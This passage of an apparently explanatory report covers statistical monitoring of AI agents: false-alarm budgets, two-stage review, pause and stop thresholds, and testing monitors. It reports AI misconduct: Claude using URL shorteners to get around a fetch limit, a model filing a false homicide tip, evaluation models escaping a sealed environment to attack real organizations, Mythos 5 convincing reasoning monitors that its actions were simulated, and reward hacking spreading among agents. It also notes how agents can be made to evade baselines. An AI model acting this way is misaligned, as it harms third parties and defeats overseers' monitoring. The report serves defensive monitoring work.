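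Unlogged changes are an even bigger obstacle. Suppose an unreported prompt edit raises the agent's mean to 48, and one harmless day in 1,000 falls between such an edit and the rebuilding of the baseline. The count will exceed the threshold of 48.6 on about 39% of those days. That alone causes a false alarm on one day in 2,600, about 43 times the target rate of 1 in 111,000, however steady the agent is the rest of the time. For counts of records, tokens or tool calls, the target is therefore probably unachievable unless the change log is nearly perfect.

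The target is more realistic for features that the task keeps constant, such as whom the refund agent may email. Few prompt edits would change this, so a fixed rule causes a false alarm only when the company changes the agent's job or allows an exception without updating the rule.

Experience with monitoring employees also suggests that the choice of feature matters more than how steady the subject's behavior is. Google has used Facade, an anomaly detector for insider threats, since 2018. The system judges each access to a document, database or internal service in context, including who has used that resource before and what the employee's peers do. *Facade* (2024) reports an extremely low false-positive rate, even though the system monitors people, who vary more than agents do. An agent's monitor could use the same kind of context, for example by checking whether other refund agents ever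 read a given table.

The best-known field figure for alert rates on AI agents comes from Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for companies to build their own agents. ai-era's *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, which summarizes a March 2026 conference talk by two Salesforce security staff, reports that the platform handles about 1.8 million prompts a day from more than 12,000 active agents. According to the summary, Salesforce's monitor reduces these to fewer than 30 alerts, or fewer than one per 60,000 prompts.

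That looks close to the target, but the monitor scores sessions, and a session can contain many prompts. With ten prompts per session, the rate would be one alert in 6,000 sessions. The 60,000 to 1 figure isn't a signal-to-noise ratio, although ai-era calls it one, because it doesn't show how many of the 30 alerts were real. It also doesn't show how many attacks the monitor missed, and any monitor can get down to 30 alerts a day with a high enough limit. The speakers also reported that scoring each agent within its organization gave substantially fewer false positives than scoring users alone. That result is more relevant to the premise that agents are steady, but they gave no figures for the difference.

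### Too many features

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% sounds strict, but monitors rarely watch only one feature. Machine Learning Week's *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (2026) describes a trial on Agentforce agents with more than 30 behavioral features. If a monitor has 50 independent features and each one alarms on 0.1% of harmless runs, the share of harmless runs with at least one alarm is:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ = 4.9%

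In the example with a million runs, that means almost 49,000 false alarms, and precision falls from 0.9% to about 0.02%.

The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of features. Each of the 50 features may then raise an alarm on only 0.002% of harmless runs, which keeps the total at or below 0.1% even if the features are related. If the feature values follow a bell curve, each limit moves from 3.1 to 4.1 standard deviations above the mean. The agent's limit rises by two records and the clerk's by 15, so the correction reduces sensitivity much less for a steady agent.

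A team can also combine the features into one score and set a single limit. Suppose it adds up the distances from the mean, in standard deviations, for five independent features such as records read and tables opened. The table compares this sum with five separately corrected limits. Both methods have an overall false-alarm rate of 0.1%:

| Effect of the theft | Caught by the sum | Caught by separate limits |
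|---|---|---|
| Raises all five features by 2 standard deviations | 92% | 27% |
| Raises one feature by 5 standard deviations | 20% | 93% |

The sum works best against a theft that leaves small traces in many places, and the separate limits work best against one that leaves a large trace in one place. A team that expects both kinds can run both methods and split the acceptable false-alarm rate evenly between them.

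Features are seldom independent. An agent that reads more records usually also makes more calls and uses more tokens, so the sum varies more than the formula for independent features predicts. Ranking each new sum against the sums of the reference runs corrects for this without a formula.

Salesforce's monitor combines deviations at the user, agent and organization levels. ai-era correctly argues that random noise rarely produces deviations at all three levels at once, but a single prompt edit at a customer can cause deviations at both the agent and organization levels. Adding more features doesn't always help. Salesforce's team dropped a measure of database query complexity because the agents write the queries themselves, so the measure mostly reflected the agents' design. Simple counts of calls and of access to sensitive data worked better.

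### Many alarms with one cause

An average false-alarm rate also doesn't show whether the alarms are spread out or clustered. Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent together average one false alarm a day, so each copy has a 0.1% chance of one on any day. If the copies were independent, 37% of days would have no false alarms, and fewer than one day in 1,000 would have more than five.

But the copies share a model, a prompt and tools. If an update to the order-lookup tool makes every copy call it twice, they could cause 1,000 false alarms in one morning after 999 days with none, which still averages one a day.

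A trial period would probably miss this problem. If such an update happens on one day in 1,000, a 90-day trial has a 91% chance of not including one. The team will then have seen 90,000 harmless agent-days without a false alarm. If it treats those agent-days as independent, it will conclude with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1 in 30,000, when the true rate is 1 in 1,000. The trial contains only 90 days of evidence about causes that affect every copy.

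Security companies already see AI agents set off alarms in groups. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) describes a rule that blocks programs from decrypting saved browser credentials. GStack, a popular add-on for coding agents, has a browsing feature that decrypts these credentials, so the rule can fire on any machine where an agent uses it. One run can also cause a series of alarms. When Sophos blocked OpenAI's Codex from downloading a Python installer with one Windows program, the agent tried several variations and then switched to a second program, which another rule blocked. An analyst would have seen several alarms within about ten minutes, all from one attempt to install legitimate software.

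The remedy is to group alarms that probably share a cause. Software could combine all alarms that started within the same hour and share the same configuration, feature and direction. The analyst would then open one case containing 1,000 alarms and could start by checking the log for changes to the tool.

A group still needs an investigation, because the shared cause could be malicious. Even a confirmed harmless cause isn't enough to close the case, because one of the 1,000 copies could also be leaking data. An analyst who inspects 20 copies at random has only a 2% chance of picking that one. Comparing each copy with the group's new average is much more likely to reveal it.

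### Limits based on review hours and costs

The easiest way to set a threshold is to start from the time analysts have. If they have two hours a day for agent alarms and each alarm takes 20 minutes, they can review six a day. A fleet that makes 36,000 runs a day can then have an alarm rate of 1 in 6,000, and the team picks the threshold that gives this rate on recent harmless runs. If each alarm took 15 hours, the average for detection and response in the Trellix survey, the team could handle only one every week or two.

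The team should allow for extra noise from new agents. Salesforce's staff expect it during roughly an agent's first 14 days, and they advise warning analysts so that the analysts don't lose trust in the monitor.

Review hours don't show whether the alarms are worth reviewing, or whether the company should hire another analyst. That depends on what a miss and a false alarm cost. Reviewing a case pays off on average when:

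probability of x under theft / probability of x under normal behavior > (1 − b)/b × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Here x is the observed value, and the cost of a miss is the loss that a review would have prevented, minus the cost of the review. Suppose one agent-day in 100,000 involves a theft of eight extra records, a false alarm costs $50 of an analyst's time, and a miss costs $100,000. The right-hand side is then about 100,000 × 50/100,000 = 50, so a day's count should trigger an alarm when it is more than 50 times as likely under theft as under normal behavior. For the agent, that happens above 46 records.

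| Cost of a miss | Agent's limit | Harmless days with an alarm | Days of theft caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 48.3 | 1 in 55,000 | 45% |
| $100,000 | 46.0 | 1 in 690 | 85% |
| $10 million | 43.7 | 1 in 30 | 98% |

When a miss costs 10,000 times as much, the agent's limit moves by fewer than five records, so a team can set a reasonable limit for a steady agent without a precise estimate of the damage. The middle row would give the clerk a limit of 154 records. A thief who took eight extra records a day through the clerk's account would almost never exceed it, so reviewing the clerk's busy days to catch such a small theft isn't worth the money.

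With the agent's limit of 46, only one alarm in about 170 would be real. Reviewing 170 alarms costs about $8,600, which is worth spending to prevent a $100,000 loss if the analyst still recognizes the theft after reviewing so many harmless days.

Tests of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, suggest that this is too optimistic. The agent normally asks its user to approve commands, and Anthropic compared people's decisions with those of auto mode, an automated check that can replace user approval. According to Hyrax's account of the results, testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Security analysts would probably do better, because they are trained to look for attacks and have more time per case. If analysts recognized only 17% of thefts, 170 reviews would still prevent an average loss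 of $17,000, which is more than the reviews cost, but at 5% they would prevent only $5,000, which is less.

If extra false alarms make analysts less attentive, the best threshold triggers fewer alarms than the one the formula gives. A team can measure attentiveness by occasionally adding a staged theft to the queue and recording how often analysts recognize it.

### Two-stage review

Another way to protect analysts' attention is to put an automated reviewer between them and the monitor. A cheap statistical test scores every run, and a language model reads only the ones it flags. In the example with a million runs, the first stage passes on 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Suppose the second stage keeps 95% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones:

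| | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second stage | 8.55 | 20 | 30% |

The language model reviews about 1,000 runs instead of a million. At ten cents per review, that would cost about $100 instead of $100,000. The overall false-alarm rate is now 1 in 50,000, which would have been hard to reach with the first stage alone, whatever limit it placed on a count.

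Auto mode also has two stages, so its results offer a rough check on these assumed rates. According to gu-log (2026), which relays Anthropic's evaluation, the first stage alone flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls that it should have allowed, and the two stages together flagged 0.4%. The second stage therefore kept about 5% of the false alarms. Adding it also raised the share of missed cases, from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted.

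These figures imply that the second stage kept 96% of the true alarms on the synthetic attacks and 89% on the real cases. If it kept true alarms at those rates and 5% of the false alarms, precision in the example would be about 15% instead of 30%. That is still a large improvement. But the figures come from a first stage that classifies commands, and runs flagged by a statistical baseline could be easier or harder to judge. The open-weight judge that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged 17% of harmless runs. If it also kept 17% of the first stage's false alarms, precision would be only about 5%.

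A looser first limit sends the second stage harmful runs that it would otherwise never see, but it also sends more false alarms. Suppose the looser limit catches 99% of harmful runs and flags 2% of harmless ones. In a million runs, the second stage would then receive 20,000 false alarms and pass on 400 of them, along with 9.4 true alarms. The monitor would catch about one more harmful run, but its precision would drop from 30% to 2.3%. The 380 additional false alarms for people to review are a much bigger problem than the extra computation for the language model.

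An automated reviewer has the advantage of being more consistent than a tired analyst. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that the automated check's block rate stayed flat however long the session lasted. *Rising From the Ashes* (Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues, 2026) lists insider-threat detection among the defenses that have needed too much human effort, and argues that AI agents could apply the same scrutiny to every case. But a consistent model that misjudges one kind of theft will probably misjudge it every time.

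Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, which entered private preview in September 2026, is a commercial example of staged review. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers. Statistical tests and small machine-learning models scan all sessions for outliers. A reasoning layer then examines the flagged sessions, gives a verdict and explains it in plain language. A third layer looks at individual tool calls and the history of their parameters.

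*Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the example of an inventory agent. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent keeps calling the same tool until it has retrieved the whole catalog. No call causes an error or breaks a policy, but a count of the calls can show that the pattern is unusual. A language model can also use the user's request to assess whether a stock check would require the entire catalog.

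Each finding has a severity level, recommended actions and, according to the Google Cloud developer reference, a confidence score from 0 to 1. A team could set its alarm threshold on that score, but a score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean that 90% of such findings are real. To find the actual share, the team would have to count how many of, say, 100 findings with scores near 0.9 its analysts judged to be real. Google's overview gives no detection or false-alarm rates. Google is working on letting customers write their own detectors and check their accuracy on past traffic, which would make it easier to choose a threshold before going live.

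### What Intezer's alert data show

*When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, a study by the security company Intezer, found that AI-related alerts rose 685% between February and June 2026 and that 94.1% of them were noise. The study covered about 16.9 million alerts, of which some 73,000 (0.43%) were related to AI. Intezer sells AI-driven alert triage, which is a kind of automated second stage.

The study gives 685% as the growth in AI's share of all alerts in one place and as the growth in the number of AI-related alerts in another. It also reports an 18-fold rise in six months, while a rise of 685% is roughly eightfold. The longer period may explain the difference, but Intezer considers its data stable across regions only from February to June, so the 685% figure is safer to use.

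The "AI-related" category includes alerts that no agent triggered, such as those for phishing emails that impersonate AI companies and employees' first sign-ins to ChatGPT. Intezer classed 0.02% of the alerts, about 15, as real attacks, and found no confirmed attack carried out by an organization's own agent. It classed 5.8% as genuine risks rather than attacks, mainly people running coding agents with the permission prompts turned off. The precision of these alerts was therefore 0.02% if only attacks count as real, and 5.8% if risks count too. A team has to decide whether to count risks before it sets a target for precision.

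Intezer defines noise as legitimate activity that triggers a detection written before AI agents existed. For example, the installer for Anthropic's Claude desktop app triggered a ransomware rule at several customers. The 94.1% figure shows how badly old rules can fit new software, and a baseline built from an agent's own runs could do much better or worse. Intezer also reports "false-positive rates" of 77% to 99% for the noisiest detections, but these are the shares of alerts that were harmless, not false-alarm rates.

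A single detection at one customer produced 55% of the alerts in the data that received a "critical" verdict. It misclassified a coding agent's setup of its working environment as an attacker moving tools between machines.

Intezer's automated triage closed 81.7% of the AI-related alerts, sent 5.4% (about 3,900) to a human analyst, and flagged the rest for follow-up. It judged 79.8% of all the alerts benign, but the researchers later classed 94.1% as noise, so at least 14% of the alerts were noise that the software had judged suspicious or malicious. Intezer benefits from the conclusion that companies get too many false alarms, and its own researchers decided which alerts were noise. But the study also reveals weaknesses in the company's own verdicts, which makes it more credible than a typical sales document.

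### When to log, pause or stop

An alarm doesn't have to go to an analyst. The monitor can log the run for later, pause it before its next action or stop the agent altogether. A response is worth its cost when the probability of harm is above:

cost of responding to a harmless run / (that cost + loss prevented if the run is harmful)

Suppose the response would prevent a loss of $100,000:

| Response | Cost if the run is harmless | Minimum probability of harm |
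|---|---|---|
| Log the run | Almost nothing | Almost zero |
| Pause the run until an analyst has checked it | $200 | 0.2% |
| Stop the agent and all its copies | $10,000 | 9% |

Logging alone doesn't prevent harm, but it preserves evidence for tests that detect changes across many runs. In the earlier example, the first stage has a precision of 0.9%, which could justify a pause but not a full stop. After the second stage, precision is 30%, which justifies either. A pause is still better if it prevents the same loss. A full stop makes sense when the harm could continue elsewhere, for instance because a thief has credentials that every copy of the agent uses.

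The loss an alarm prevents depends on what the agent is about to do. In its research on auto mode, Anthropic graded harm from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0 because the user could undo it, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. A monitor could log an odd lookup but pause an equally odd run that is about to send customer records outside the company. To pause a run, the monitor would have to work while the agent is running. Google's system analyzes sessions separately to avoid slowing the agent down, so it can't hold a call before the tool executes it.

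Whether a pause helps also depends on who responds to it. According to Hyrax, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, so asking the employee who started a run to confirm it will often do little more than delay it. Someone who hasn't already approved dozens of similar requests should decide instead.

Salesforce plans to skip human review for the most extreme scores. Its monitor now runs in daily batches, with a delay of 12 to 24 hours, but the team wants it to end a session or revoke its access immediately when the score is "statistically impossible". This is reasonable when an agent is exporting a whole database, but risky as a general rule, because a harmless prompt edit can produce a score as extreme as a theft.

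A single tool update could then shut down a whole fleet of 1,000 copies. A company can limit the damage by capping automatic shutdowns at a few copies an hour. If more copies than that cross the alarm threshold, the monitor can block irreversible actions such as refunds and outgoing emails across the fleet until somebody has checked the change log. The agents could keep looking up orders in the meantime. The block would also limit the harm from a malicious instruction in a shared document.

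## Testing the monitor and finding what it misses

A team needs to know how often a monitor will be wrong before letting it pause or stop an agent. Published tests are a poor guide to this. Abbasi and colleagues reviewed eleven works on detectors that read agent traces. In the test sets that mixed harmless and harmful runs, between 16.5% and 86.3% of the samples were attacks or anomalies. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of harmful runs and flags 5% of harmless ones. If 86.3% of all runs are harmful, 99% of the runs it flags will be harmful. That share falls to 78% if 16.5% of all runs are harmful, and to 1.8% if only 0.1% are.

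### A test procedure

The team should first set aside normal runs that the monitor won't see until the test, choosing them by date and configuration. A random split puts runs from the same morning and the same prompt version on both sides, so the test runs closely resemble the reference runs. It is better to fit the baseline on runs from June to August, set the limit on September's runs and test on October's, including at least one prompt version that first appeared in October. The false-alarm rate for that version shows how often to expect false alarms after a change that nobody reports. Of the eleven works in Abbasi and colleagues' review, three didn't test for drift and eight tested for it only in a limited way, such as by trying the detector on new tasks.

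October may contain few harmless changes, so the team should make some. It can reword the system prompt, add a tool, change the format of a tool's output or switch to the next model version, then replay the same 50 tickets after each change. Twenty changes would produce 1,000 runs, but the 50 runs under one change will often trigger alarms together, so the team should count changes instead of runs. If none of the 20 changes causes a burst of alarms, the team can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 14% of such changes would cause one.

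Next, the team plants faults of known size. For the agent that reads an average of 40 records a day with a standard deviation of 2, a limit of 46 should catch a theft of four extra records on 16% of days, six on 50% and eight on 84%. If the measured rates are much lower, the logs are probably missing some of the reads. The team can also report the smallest theft that the monitor catches on 90% of days, which is about nine records for this agent.

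Introducing faults into the agent's surroundings tests a monitor better than adding records to a log file, which tests little more than the monitor's arithmetic. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave agents math problems and a calculator that occasionally returned corrupted results. They knew what the calculator had returned, so they could compare it with what the model used later and what the detectors reported. Across eight models and up to 1,000 traces for each, the most common mismatch was that a model replaced a corrupted number without calling the calculator again. The error did not spread, but a detector that looked for a second call recorded that no check had taken place.

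A team should record whether each planted fault changed what the agent did. Suppose the team hides a malicious instruction in each of 100 tickets. The agent obeys 40 of these instructions, and the monitor flags 36 of those 40 runs and none of the others. The monitor has caught 90% of the harmful runs, although it flagged only 36% of all the runs.

Real incidents are also worth including because they contain details a tester wouldn't invent. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) supplements its synthetic anomalies with failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Logs from other companies will contain tools that a monitor may flag just because they are unfamiliar. A team can avoid this by re-enacting the incident with its own agent.

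The final report should give the detection rate at the false-alarm rate the team can afford. Overall accuracy is nearly meaningless when harm is rare, since a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99.9% accurate at a base rate of 0.1%. Accuracy on a balanced test set can also favor the wrong monitor. Suppose analysts can handle one alarm per 6,000 runs:

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs caught when it flags 5% of harmless runs | 95% | 85% |
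| Accuracy at that setting, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless runs | 95% | 90% |
| Harmful runs caught when it flags 1 in 6,000 harmless runs | 10% | 60% |

Monitor A is more accurate, but Monitor B catches six times as many harmful runs at the setting the team would use. To confirm a false-alarm rate below 1 in 6,000, the team needs about 18,000 independent harmless runs without an alarm.

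### Why invented anomalies give circular results

Suppose a detector flags any run with an unfamiliar tool call. Its developer tests it by inserting such calls into normal runs, and the detector finds every one. This confirms that the code works, but it doesn't show whether real attacks involve unfamiliar tool calls.

Published tests are often partly circular in this way. *Trajectory Guard* inserted one to three invalid steps into each good run. In one example, an agent checking roaming charges and adding international calling to a phone plan also searched for new applications to download. *TrajAD* also made its anomalies by altering correct runs. The two kinds of anomaly in the TraceAegis test match that detector's two checks.

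Results on synthetic data can also be misleading about false alarms. Zavrak cites a classifier that was built on 35,000 synthetic traces and flagged 66.7% of benign data. Synthetic scores can be too low as well as too high. Rimal's detectors, for example, scored far worse on synthetic tool misuse than on real trajectories.

A team can reduce the problem by asking someone who hasn't seen the monitor's features to write the faults. The request should name a harm, such as "get a customer's address to an outsider", and leave the method open. As another safeguard, the developers of AgentDrift, a benchmark described by Abbasi and colleagues, ran a simple classifier on surface features to confirm that those features weren't enough to solve it. A team can run the same check with run length and number of calls. If these separate the planted runs from the normal ones, the test is too easy.

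### Harm inside the normal range

Even a well-tested monitor will miss harm that looks ordinary. Suppose a company has two customers named Alice Moreno, and the refund agent emails one of them about the other's order. The agent makes its usual calls in the usual order and uses a typical number of tokens. The recipient is new, but that is true of almost every run. Checking where the address came from doesn't help either, because it came from a customer record, as it should.

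The mistake is visible only when the email is compared with the ticket. The software that sends the email can look up the customer number on the ticket and refuse any other customer's address. It has to take that number from the ticket queue rather than from the agent, which may have picked the wrong Alice in its first step.

According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. On a police website's page about an unsolved homicide, the model filled in the tip form and falsely claimed to have seen someone matching the description. Its instructions banned logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms. By the police department's account, the tip arrived on July 18 and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on September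 28.

Submitting a form was presumably routine for an agent with this job, so the submission would hardly have stood out against a baseline of its actions. A rule that allowed form submissions only on the company's own test sites would have prevented the tip.

Another action in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) would have been easier to catch with a baseline. Claude used URL shortening services to get around limits in its web fetching tool. Each fetch may have looked ordinary, but a monitor that recorded domains could have flagged a shortening service the first time it appeared.

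Someone who controls an agent and knows roughly what its monitor measures can make the agent imitate normal behavior, so a company needs some controls that don't depend on how unusual an action is.

### Faults that every run repeats

A baseline also can't reveal a fault that was there from the start, such as the refund agent copying card details. The question-answering agents that Mehta tested often had such faults on hard questions. Among 61 combinations of model and hard question in which the agent kept to one or two action sequences, 52 were scored as wrong. By Mehta's count, the agent really had committed to a wrong answer in about 70% of these.

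A team can catch these faults by having people check a sample of the reference runs before accepting them as normal. This works best for the most common faults, which are also the ones a baseline hides most completely. If a fault affects every run, checking one run is enough to reveal it, and if it affects 10% of runs, a random sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty run. The reviewers need to check outcomes, such as whether the customer was entitled to the refund, because the steps in a faulty run will look the same as in every other run.

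### Rare work and common harm

Sometimes a monitor ranks a legitimate run as more suspicious than a bad one. Suppose a product recall requires the refund agent to refund 400 orders in one run, which it has never done before. The same agent has been approving refunds after the return deadline in 10% of its runs. With 300 reference runs, the recall run gets a p-value of 1/301, and a run with a late refund gets about 0.1.

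Moving the threshold can't fix this, because any threshold sensitive enough to catch the late refunds will also flag the recall. The team needs information from outside the baseline. An approved work order for the recall would explain the 400 refunds, and comparing order dates with the return policy would reveal the late ones.

The test can also miss rare work, since a month of held-out runs may not include a recall, an audit or a year-end closing. The team can list such jobs from the past year and replay them with the harmless changes.

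### When agents pick up a fault from one another

If a company learns what is normal from its whole group of agents, it runs a risk that they copy each other's misbehavior. Vaid (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions prohibited writing code just to satisfy the tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. In the team experiments, agents could also open a shared file of their teammates' code, which in most cases labeled each submission as accepted or rejected.

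Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, 94% of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Labeling a cheat as rejected didn't stop the cheating. After an AI reviewer had turned down nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw one still cheated.

Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, but the effect also appeared in the other OpenAI models. With GPT-4.1, adding one accepted cheat to the file raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

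Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabeled code of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Some problems are probably easier to cheat on than others, which could explain part of this gap. Vaid's team experiments that changed only the contents of the file are stronger evidence that exposure causes cheating.

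A baseline learned from other agents quickly comes to include such a cheat as normal. Each network had 191 agents that weren't planted, so 11% is about 21 agents. A monitor that flags behavior seen in fewer than 1% of those 191 would stop flagging the cheat once two of them had done it. A rolling baseline would also come to include the cheat, as it would a slow theft.

A fixed reference built from agents working alone would still show the change. If 7% of those agents cheat, a team would expect about 13 cheaters among 191 agents, so 57 would stand out. But using it may also flag harmless collaboration, so the team should build a second one from agents that share a file of verified honest work.

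Either reference needs a feature that distinguishes cheating from honest work. All the agents had the same five tools, and in the first experiment every cheater wrote original code, so a table of tool calls or a search for duplicated text would probably have missed the cheating. Vaid's detector examined the submitted code and the test results.

After an alarm, restarting the agents that saw the cheat should remove most of its effect. In the experiments, agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem 70% of the time within the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Deleting the cheat from the shared file also seems sensible, although Vaid didn't test whether this stops the spread.

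### An incident in Anthropic's logs

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a case in which the evidence was in the logs for months. Claude models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into a practice machine to find hidden text. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In six runs, models gained access to the systems of three real organizations.

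The earliest of these runs was from April. Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment. By July 24, Anthropic had identified all three incidents. The two affected organizations it had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed anything either. The review covered 141,006 runs but missed a set of transcripts in which Anthropic later found a fourth incident. That incident had taken place in January and came to light only in August.

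A baseline of tool calls would probably not have caught these runs. The models' assignment was to break into computers, so scanning for machines and guessing passwords were normal. Comparing each run with others of the same exercise might not have helped either, because four of the six runs attacked the same company. If those runs had been in the baseline, the attack would have counted as normal.

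The best candidate is a baseline of the machines that each run contacted. In a sealed exercise, a normal run reaches only the practice machines, so a public internet address would be new. One model scanned about 9,000 targets, which should have been especially easy to detect. But the internet connection may have been open from the first run, and if so, the baseline could have included internet traffic too. A fixed rule against any outside connection would have avoided this problem because it doesn't depend on what earlier runs did.

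The monitor would also have had to raise the alarm quickly. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was public for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in that time. A monitor that processed its logs once a day would have caught the package too late to prevent this.

Anthropic later tested its newer monitors on the incidents. Its live blocking monitors caught the behavior reliably, and the automated check in Claude Code would have blocked two of the three main incidents. Monitors that read the models' reasoning afterward missed the malicious package, because they accepted Mythos 5's repeated statements that everything was a simulation. Anthropic already knew about these incidents, so the monitors may do worse on new ones.

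### Controls that don't depend on rarity

Three other controls can cover much of what a baseline misses, though each has gaps of its own:

| Problem | Fixed permission limit | Check against the assigned task | Sampled review of unflagged runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One email to the wrong Alice | Blocks it | Finds it by comparing customer numbers | Will probably miss it |
| Card details copied on every run | Blocks it, if somebody thought to forbid it | May find it | Finds it quickly |
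| Legitimate recall with 400 refunds | May block it until someone approves | Clears it | Doesn't help |
| Cheating that spreads through a team | Helps little | Finds it by running hidden tests | Finds it once it is common |
| Internet access in a sealed exercise | Blocks it | May accept the agent's explanation | Will probably miss it |

A weakness of fixed permission limits is that people write them in advance. The instructions behind the false police tip listed several banned actions but omitted the relevant one, so a list of permitted actions is safer than a list of banned ones. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic has since set a much stricter limit, turning off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

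**Checks against the assigned task** range from a database lookup to a language model that reads the whole trace. AlignmentCheck, part of the LlamaFirewall toolkit, uses a language model this way and doesn't require training on the company's own runs. The missed package shows how such a check can fail. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from that incident one at a time, without the earlier context. The copies were much more likely than the original model to recognize a real system. This suggests that the reviewer should judge the tool outputs before it reads the agent's reasoning.

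**Sampled review** is the only one of the three that estimates how much the monitor misses. Vaid's study did this on a small scale. Language models read every flagged submission and a random 10% of the unflagged ones, without knowing which condition each agent was in. Suppose a company does the same for a month. Its monitor catches 45 harmful runs, and the reviewers find two more in their 10% sample. The monitor has missed about 20 in total, so it caught roughly 45 of 65, or 69%. With only two found, the number of misses could plausibly be from 2 to 70, which puts the detection rate between about 40% and 95%.

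A small random sample will probably miss very rare harm. A random 300 of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review would have had about a 1% chance of including any of the six harmful ones. A team can improve its odds by reading a larger share of the runs that ended in something irreversible, such as a refund or an outgoing email. To keep the estimate fair, it has to divide the number of harmful runs it finds in each group by the fraction of that group it sampled. A harmful run from a group sampled at 50% then counts as two, and one from a group sampled at 1% counts as 100.
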